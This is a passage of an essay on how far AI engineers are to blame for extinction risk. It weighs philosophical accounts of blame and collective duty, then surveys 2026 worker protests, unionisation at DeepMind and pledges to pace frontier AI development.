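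The formula works with any probabilities, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that we shouldn't always use the person's own. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may think a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the warning. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability the person *should* have had. If Felix has ignored the evidence about AI, he is like the doctor, and his low estimate doesn't excuse him.

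Felix is harder to judge if he has read everything Ruth has read and still disagrees. Unlike the doctor, who could have found the answer in a leaflet, he has nowhere to look up the risk of extinction from AI. His estimate is far below the 5% median in the survey of AI researchers. That gap should worry him, but it doesn't prove him unreasonable, since the researchers disagree widely with one another.

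Ignoring what people actually believed would also be a mistake. Suppose the evidence supports Felix's 0.1%. If we judge both engineers by the evidence, Ruth's figure drops to 32, even though she was willing to go ahead when she thought it was 3,200. A better rule might be to use the higher of two probabilities, the one a person had and the one they should have had. This holds the drunk driver to the real danger and Ruth to her own estimate. But we can't use expected marginal harm to work out what Felix should have believed, because we need a probability to calculate it.

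### Does a queue of replacements reduce the blame?

When Ruth joined the company, few people could do her job. Suppose that if she had refused it, others would have done half of her work, so she added 1,600 expected deaths a year. Universities have since trained hundreds of people with the same skills, and others would now do 95% of her work without her, so she adds 160. If expected marginal harm measures blame, her blame has fallen by nine-tenths, even though she does the same work for the same reasons.

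The figure could become negative. If her most likely replacement were much more reckless, Ruth would save lives by staying, and she would get credit under this measure even if she stayed only for the salary. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result because they never let blameworthiness fall below zero and don't praise people for good outcomes they didn't intend.

Roughly, they count an outcome as intended if the person would not have done the act if it made no difference to that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He wants to kill Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it couldn't hurt Rufus, but he would have planted it whether or not it hurt Sibella. He therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

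Ruth would gladly do the same work if it carried no risk, so she doesn't intend extinction, just as Louis doesn't intend Sibella's death. A colleague who took the job because he *wants* AI to replace humanity would have the same expected marginal harm as Ruth if he worked as effectively and had the same beliefs about the risk. Their degrees of blameworthiness would also match if quitting required an equal sacrifice from each, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. They regard both blameworthiness and intention as ingredients of moral responsibility, which seems right, since most people would blame the colleague far more than Ruth.

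Degree of responsibility gives a different answer when someone else would have caused the harm anyway. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands by with another rock and would have thrown it if she hadn't. Suzy made no difference to whether the bottle broke. But Billy did not throw, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without her throw. Nothing else has to change for her throw to be decisive, so her degree of responsibility is 1 by Chockler and Halpern's definition. If both had thrown and Suzy's rock had arrived first, it would be 1/2, because we would have to remove Billy's throw to make hers decisive.

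By this definition, only people who have already acted can reduce Ruth's responsibility, so surplus colleagues reduce it but a queue of applicants doesn't. This is a useful way to separate pre-emption from overdetermination, and it explains why "someone else would have done it" sounds like a worse excuse than "a thousand of us did it".

A person's degree of responsibility doesn't settle how much to blame them, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definition. They say that President Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to decide whether he did something reprehensible, we would also have to consider what else he could have done. Similarly, if George, the unemployed chemist, takes the weapons job to keep out a more zealous rival, his degree of responsibility for what he makes may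 be 1, but he may still have a good justification.

### Subscribers, taxpayers and lecturers

Parfit notes that people ordinarily say someone caused a harm only if their act was its chief or immediate cause. On his account, an act can harm someone even if it is a remote part of the cause, as long as the victim would otherwise have escaped the harm. Expected marginal harm therefore covers the firms that supply chips and electricity and anyone who pays for a chatbot, as well as the people who build AI.

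Suppose that $2 million of a company's spending speeds up AI as much as a year of the example engineer's work, and that a tenth of a $240 annual subscription goes on such spending. A subscriber then adds

(24 / 2,000,000) × 3,200 = 0.04 expected deaths a year.

We would not tolerate a motorist who ran a 4% risk each year of killing a pedestrian, but few people think of a chatbot subscription that way. Most subscribers have the excuse that they know little about the danger. Taxpayers whose governments subsidise AI have a different excuse, because they could be taken to court for refusing to pay, and the government would probably borrow the missing money anyway.

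These excuses don't apply to a university lecturer who teaches machine learning and knows where the graduates go. Suppose the course each year leads one student to do capabilities work instead of something harmless. After ten years, ten former students each add 3,200 expected deaths a year, so the lecturer's teaching adds 32,000 a year. If expected marginal harm measured blame, the lecturer would be ten times as blameworthy as any of the engineers.

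That seems wrong, because each student was free to choose another job. Someone else's informed choice came between the lecture and the harm, which matters morally even if the lecturer could predict that choice. Expected marginal harm can't reflect this difference, because it depends only on effects. The 32,000 figure is still useful to a lecturer deciding what to teach, since changing the course might do more good than persuading any one graduate to quit.

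### Is an hour's overtime worse than murder?

If the example engineer works 2,000 hours a year, 3,200 expected deaths a year come to 1.6 an hour. By this measure, working an extra hour is worse than murdering one person, because it multiplies a tiny probability by the world's population. Anyone who raises the chance of extinction by one in 8 billion does as much expected harm as someone who is certain to kill one person. If we also counted 8 trillion possible future people, the expected loss would be about 1,600 lives an hour.

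The multiplication also makes the result depend on guesses that nobody can test. Suppose Ruth is 99% sure that delaying AI would make no difference to the risk, but sees a 1% chance that a year's delay would cut it by a percentage point. Her year's work still adds 32 expected deaths. Now suppose she also sees a 2% chance that a year's delay would *raise* the risk by a point, perhaps because chips would pile up and AI would then advance more suddenly. That subtracts 64, so her work now prevents 32 expected deaths on balance. It would be absurd for the difference between 1% and 2% to turn her from a public danger into a benefactor.

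Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids this problem because it measures how much more likely a person made an outcome, not how bad the outcome would be. But used by itself, it gives too little weight to the size of the harm. If we ignore costs, the truck driver has a degree of 1 in 100 for the deaths in the village, and Ruth has a degree of 1 in 2.5 million for extinction. The driver's degree is 25,000 times higher, whereas Ruth is 64,000 times worse by expected deaths. Neither ratio is a believable comparison of blame. We blame people more when they gamble with more lives, but not in strict proportion. A reckless motorist who endangers a coach with 50 passengers is worse than one who endangers a cyclist, but hardly 50 times worse.

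Parfit's example of the nuclear engineer shows that ignoring small chances altogether would be no better. But a probability can be large enough to matter for a decision and still be very weak evidence of how much blame the person who made the decision deserves.

### What if nothing goes wrong?

Ruth is equally to blame under this measure whether the project ends safely or kills everyone. People who accept moral luck think the result matters too, as it might for the friends who dropped bricks from a bridge.

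Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame using a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have zero. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should expect to have, given what they know, so each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. Examining the rifles would show who killed the prisoner, but not what any of the ten had been willing to do.

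People sometimes judge each other in this way even when the result hurts. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, quote a news story about Bobby McDonald, who tied with his opponent on 669 votes in a city council election in Kentucky. Ten minutes before the polls closed, his wife had called to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would presumably have won him the seat, but he didn't blame her. Neither of them had much reason to expect that one vote would decide the election, and she had been working extra hours.

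At other times the result affects how people respond. Courts usually punish a drunk driver who kills a child much more severely than one who swerves across the same road and gets home safely. Defenders of moral luck point out that the first driver killed a child and the second didn't. The first driver therefore has more to answer for and owes the family an apology and perhaps compensation, and we would think badly of anyone in that position who felt no worse than the second driver. But the death doesn't show that the first driver was more reckless or cared less about other people's lives. If blame is a judgment about a person's conduct, the two deserve the same amount, and a measure of blame should ignore the result, as expected marginal harm does.

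The risk of extinction is a further reason to judge people before we know the result. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame the engineers, so anyone who waited for proof of the harm could never condemn someone for causing it. People can blame Ruth only while the outcome is uncertain, or afterwards if they were lucky enough to survive.

### Should we blame people only when it does some good?

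A consequentialist can accept many of these objections and reply that expected marginal harm ranks acts from better to worse and was never meant to measure blame. On this view, blaming someone is itself an act and, like any other, is justified if its effects are good.

Parfit argues that an act can be wrong without being blameworthy, which he calls blameless wrongdoing. In his example, Clare could save either her own child or several strangers, and she saves her child. As a consequentialist, she believes this was wrong because the strangers' deaths are a worse outcome. But she acted out of love for her child, and people with such love generally do more good than people without it. It would have been wrong for her to get rid of that love, so she doesn't deserve blame for acting on it. Parfit adds that blame may work less well if people use it too often, so consequentialists might reserve it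 for acts that a person believes will make things much worse.

This reply solves several problems. Blaming Ruth for each hour of overtime would be pointless, as would blaming millions of subscribers, most of whom would take no notice. But it could make sense to blame her even if she is easy to replace. Suppose 20 people could do her job and would accept it. Persuading only Ruth to refuse would achieve nothing, but if public criticism made the job shameful, all 20 might refuse. The reply also gives us a reason to blame Ruth less than the colleague who wants humanity to die out, since someone with that aim is dangerous in any job.

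Blame can also do harm. It might drive out the engineers who worry most and leave their work to people who don't worry at all. If engineers know that others will judge them by their own estimates of the risk, they have a reason to stop estimating it, or at least to keep their estimates private. A consequentialist would need to know how engineers react to blame before deciding how much to blame them.

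The reply doesn't show that blame is deserved whenever it is useful. Suppose Ruth retires to a remote island where she never hears what anyone thinks of her, and blaming her wouldn't change how anyone else behaves. Blaming her would then do no good, but if she knowingly gambled with everyone's life for a salary, she would deserve blame just as much as before. Blaming an innocent executive might calm the public and help a good law pass, but the executive wouldn't deserve it. Consequentialists can answer that our sense of desert is only a habit that usually has good effects. That may explain why people have it, but engineers who wonder whether they are to blame aren't asking whether it would be useful for others to think so.

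The problem of tiny probabilities also remains, because it affects how we rank acts, not just whom we blame. If an hour's overtime adds 1.6 expected deaths, it is worse than a murder with one victim and no other effects, whether or not we blame anyone for it. A consequentialist can say that the figure of 3,200 is too uncertain to take literally, but even if the true figure is a thousand times smaller, a year of Ruth's work adds about three expected deaths. It would be hard to find another office job that most people would agree to do if it had that effect.

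## What should an engineer do if acting alone changes little?

An AI company can usually replace one engineer who quits, but it couldn't replace a thousand at once, because it would run out of qualified applicants. An engineer may therefore be right that resigning alone would achieve almost nothing, and still belong to a group that could achieve a lot by resigning together.

The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that people in this position have a duty to "collectivise", which means taking steps with others to set up or reform an institution that can prevent the harm. She argues that they also have a duty of restraint if serious harm may occur before the institution is in place. Until then, they should avoid the kinds of acts that might help to cause it.

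Kahn writes about harms that nobody coordinates, such as climate change and gentrification. The staff of a single AI company don't fit that description, because managers coordinate their work. The race between companies fits better, since nobody coordinates it as a whole.

Kahn expects the institution to be a government in most cases. A government can share out the burden, and people are more willing to make a sacrifice if they know that others will have to make it too. A government can also pick one rule where several would work. If some engineers refuse to train models above a certain size and others refuse to automate research, neither group may be large enough to slow anything down.

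### Who should hold back in the meantime?

In Kahn's example about restraint, twenty people tip chemical A into a lake, thirty tip in B and forty tip in C. Each chemical is harmless on its own, but together they give off a gas that kills six people. The gas would not have formed if any one chemical had been missing. Kahn reads Parfit as requiring restraint only from the twenty people with chemical A, since they are the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths. On Nefsky's account, all ninety had a reason to hold back, because any of them might have helped prevent the deaths.

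Kahn prefers the wider duty because it is fairer and more reliable. To check its reliability, suppose that each person has an independent 1% chance of ignoring the duty. If only the first twenty people have the duty, the chance that they all comply is 0.99^20, or 82%. If all ninety have it, the chance that at least one chemical stays out of the lake is 98%. But if each person has a 10% chance of ignoring the duty, these figures fall to 12% and 17%. Restraint can fail badly when a modest minority refuses, which is a good reason to treat it as a stopgap.

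An engineer could exercise restraint without resigning, for example by refusing to make training cheaper while still doing other work for the company. The duty Kahn describes also lapses if the harm is already inevitable, because holding back could no longer help prevent it.

### Is a duty to organise too vague or too demanding?

Kahn accepts that nobody can say in advance exactly what the duty to collectivise requires. It might mean joining a party, petitioning a government or founding a new organisation, and the first step is to find out which would work. The duty is to act *responsively*, by adjusting to what other people do, although an engineer who attends one meeting a year could still claim to be doing their part. As a rough test, someone who turns down every plausible invitation from colleagues and never suggests an alternative is failing in that duty.

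The duty could also take up a person's whole life. Kahn's examples include battery farming, financial risk and badly designed medical implants, and nobody could organise against all of them. She leaves open how much the duty demands, and whether it falls on people who contribute to a harm, benefit from it or can prevent it, or on everyone. The answers would matter a great deal for a shopper but matter less for AI engineers, who contribute to the risk, earn a living from it and have unusual power to reduce it.

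Organising can raise the same problem, because one more organiser may change little too. This is often true of the five-hundredth person to sign a letter, but less likely to be true of the first person in a team to ask whether anyone else is worried. In the union example from Nye and colleagues, an organiser should likewise go to the shift where their help might matter.

### From Project Maven to the Pentagon deal

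Google's staff won the best-known dispute of this kind. In 2018, thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Google removed the promise in February 2025 (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

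The petition committed people to nothing, but the resignations showed that some of them were serious. Project Maven still continued, with the data company Palantir taking over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. The staff changed what Google did for about seven years, but if their aim was to stop the military from using AI on drone footage, this was pre-emption at the level of companies.

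Later protests have had less effect. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Google still signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". The contract includes a line that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this line can't be enforced against the Pentagon.

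Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gives two reasons why the staff lost influence. Layoffs have weakened workers' position throughout the industry, and after Maven the company closed many of the internal mailing lists that people had used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. OpenAI's deal met more resistance. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

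Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the Google deal. By his account, he decided that Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary engineers left, but that losing a few stars would seriously hurt it. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, the chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean, and Dean and Turner both signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms and was fighting the Pentagon in court. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military use. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent him to policy staff, who never gave him their assessment. When Google signed the deal, Turner left without another job.

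Turner had a good reason to avoid a plan that depends on many people threatening to quit together, since management can break up the group by offering a few of them large bonuses. But a plan that depends on one executive fails if that executive doesn't make the threat. Turner infers from the weak contract that nobody with enough power made it. He may be right, but outsiders can't know what executives argued for in private or whether a threat would have worked.

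### A union at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff have tried to gain more lasting influence by unionising. In May 2026, 98% of those who voted in a ballot of Communication Workers Union members there backed a bid for recognition. Nolan (2026) points out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the ballot did not cover the whole staff. The organisers want Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, restore its old promise on weapons, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

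That last demand would protect people from having to take part in what they think is wrong. It could prevent harm only if enough people used it, because otherwise a more willing colleague could do the work. The organisers have also considered "research strikes", in which staff would keep making minor updates to Gemini, Google's main AI model, but avoid work likely to improve it significantly. This is close to Kahn's duty of restraint, except that people would practise it together.

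Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Google would be legally bound by the result, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) explains. The company says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

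Winning the union ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's lawyers think a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If the lawyers are right, staff could still use the union to meet and plan, which has become harder inside Google, but they would have no legal right to bargain over what they build.

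### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint effort by AI workers concerns the speed of AI development. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It received 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and eventually more than 1,300. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

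Signing did not commit anyone to stopping or slowing work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they wanted the option of a pause, rather than a pause itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it would help create common knowledge. Thousands of people can each be worried and wrongly believe that their colleagues are not. Once they all see the same list of names, they know that others share the worry and that those others know this too.

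In September, Amodei called on companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him. White describes mixed reactions from policymakers in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. It is hard to say how much Amodei's statement contributed, because OpenAI's security incident and Coxon's resignation had also caused alarm.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies to two prisoners who would do best if both stayed silent, but who each gain by betraying the other. If that is right, a company would want to race ahead even if it knew its rivals had slowed down, so only enforcement could sustain an agreement. But some companies may prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race. They would then be more like Ann in Pinkert's example, who would produce cleanly as soon as Ben did, and they would most need reliable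 evidence that their rivals had slowed down.

### A promise that depends on other people

A proposal posted online in May 2026 would ask much more of researchers. They would pledge to stop capabilities work for some number of months, but only if enough people across the leading companies made the same pledge. They could take unpaid leave or do only safety research at work. A website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the people or the companies.

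Let T be the number of signatures needed, V the value of the halt and c the cost to one researcher of taking part. If fewer than T − 1 others sign, there is no halt and signing costs nothing. If exactly T − 1 others sign, one more signature brings about the halt, which gains V and costs c. If more than that sign, the halt happens anyway and the extra signatory pays c for nothing. Signing is therefore worthwhile if

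P(exactly T − 1 others sign) × V > P(at least T − 1 others sign) × c

Suppose the pledge needs 1,000 signatures and stopping work for six months would cost a researcher $200,000. The table shows how large V must be for researchers with different expectations. The last two rows use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200.

| Expected number of other signatories | Chance of exactly 999 | Chance of at least 999 | V must exceed |
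|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1,999, all equally likely | 0.05% | 50% | $200 million |
| About 500 | 0.009% | 0.6% | $14 million |
| About 1,500 | 0.009% | 99% | $2.3 billion |

Surprisingly, the pledge is most attractive to pessimists. Someone who expects only 500 others to sign will probably never have to stop work, and if the pledge does succeed, it will probably succeed narrowly. Someone who expects 1,500 will almost certainly have to stop work, and will probably not have been needed. (The formula is too hard on this person, because it ignores the further delay when more than 1,000 people stop.)

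On the earlier assumptions about the example engineer, a six-month halt by 1,000 of the 10,000 engineers would delay dangerous AI by about a week and prevent about 1.6 million expected deaths. Even if that estimate of deaths is a thousand times too high, the halt would be worth $16 billion at $10 million per life, which is enough for all three researchers to sign. But V has to include other people's lives, because a researcher who cared only about their own survival would value the week at about $2,000 and would never sign.

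The practical obstacles are considerable:

- The organisers would have to check that signatories really worked at the companies without exposing them to their employers. If signing is risky in itself, it is no longer free when the pledge fails.
- People who walk out could lose their jobs. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who does so has 60 days to find another sponsor.
- The proposal covers Chinese companies, whose staff might face worse than dismissal. If only the more careful companies' researchers stopped, less careful rivals could catch up.
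- If progress depends mostly on chips, or if AI agents can carry on without the researchers, the halt would delay little.
- Once the halt began, each signatory could go back to work and reason that one person's return would make no difference.

The last obstacle is the inefficacy objection again, though signatories would also have a promise to keep. A union ballot avoids some of these difficulties because a public body checks who can vote and the law binds the employer. But a ballot covers only one employer in one country, whereas the pledge could cover the whole race.

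### Resign, object or stay silent?

A person who resigns gives up their access and their vote in future ballots, but becomes easier to believe. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October over its military contracts. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined to work on electricity grids and stopped working in April, the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, by combining sick leave with holiday. She also made public a clause in DeepMind's contracts that bans researchers for life from criticising the company.

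That disclosure may have helped the colleagues she left behind. Steinhorn reports that the company is considering changing the clause in existing contracts, and that staff think the bad publicity made managers more cautious with the union. Steinhorn sympathises with the union and relies on Liguori and two anonymous employees. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former staff and has already changed the contracts of new hires. But the union lost an active supporter when she left, and if everyone with doubts resigned one at a time, nobody would be left to organise.

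An engineer who stays and objects can influence many decisions, instead of just the one they might affect by quitting. But managers may learn to expect that the engineer will object and then comply. The engineer can reduce this risk by saying in advance what would make them leave, and then leaving if it happens. In 2018, DeepMind and its three founders signed a pledge that humans should never delegate the decision to kill to a machine. A pledge like that is much stronger if signatories also say what they will do if their own company weakens its limits.

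People who stay silent often say that they are saving their influence for a more important occasion. This can make sense if they know what that occasion would be, but their influence may shrink while they wait. Lovely argues that AI researchers are near the peak of their power, because they are building systems that could replace them. Silence may also lead colleagues to think that nobody shares their doubts, and the public to conclude that the risk can't be serious if the people who understand it best keep working.

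For most worried engineers, objecting together with others seems a better first step than resigning quietly, which gives up their influence without using it. A public resignation can achieve more if the person has something new to reveal or is very hard to replace.

### Does it add to the blame not to join?

Kahn notes that the duties she describes could also help settle who is to blame after a harm. We might blame the people who neglected duties that would have prevented the harm if everyone had fulfilled them. On this view, an engineer could share the blame for a catastrophe even if neither their work nor their absence from a strike made any difference.

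The added blame for not joining should depend on what an engineer would have had to sacrifice and how likely joining was to help. Friedenberg and Halpern consider a group more to blame when its members could easily have coordinated, so people who gain a safe way to join a strike lose an excuse they had before. Declining to sign "Pacing the Frontier" adds very little blame, because signatories gave up almost nothing and a thoughtful person might have found the request too weak. Refusing to join a strike with a real chance of slowing a dangerous project is more serious, although much less so for someone who would lose the right to live in the country. None of this applies to engineers with good reason to think their company reduces the risk, since they have no reason to want it to stop.

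An engineer whom the company could replace overnight adds almost nothing to the risk through their daily work. They may be more to blame for failing to join and help a group that the company couldn't replace than for the work itself.

A conditional pledge would also test the common excuse among engineers that they would stop if everyone else did. Pinkert requires this disposition of people who can't make a difference alone. If organisers could make signing safe, engineers who give this excuse would risk nothing unless enough others joined. Anyone who still refused could no longer say they were only waiting for the others, and would need another reason, such as doubting that a halt would help.
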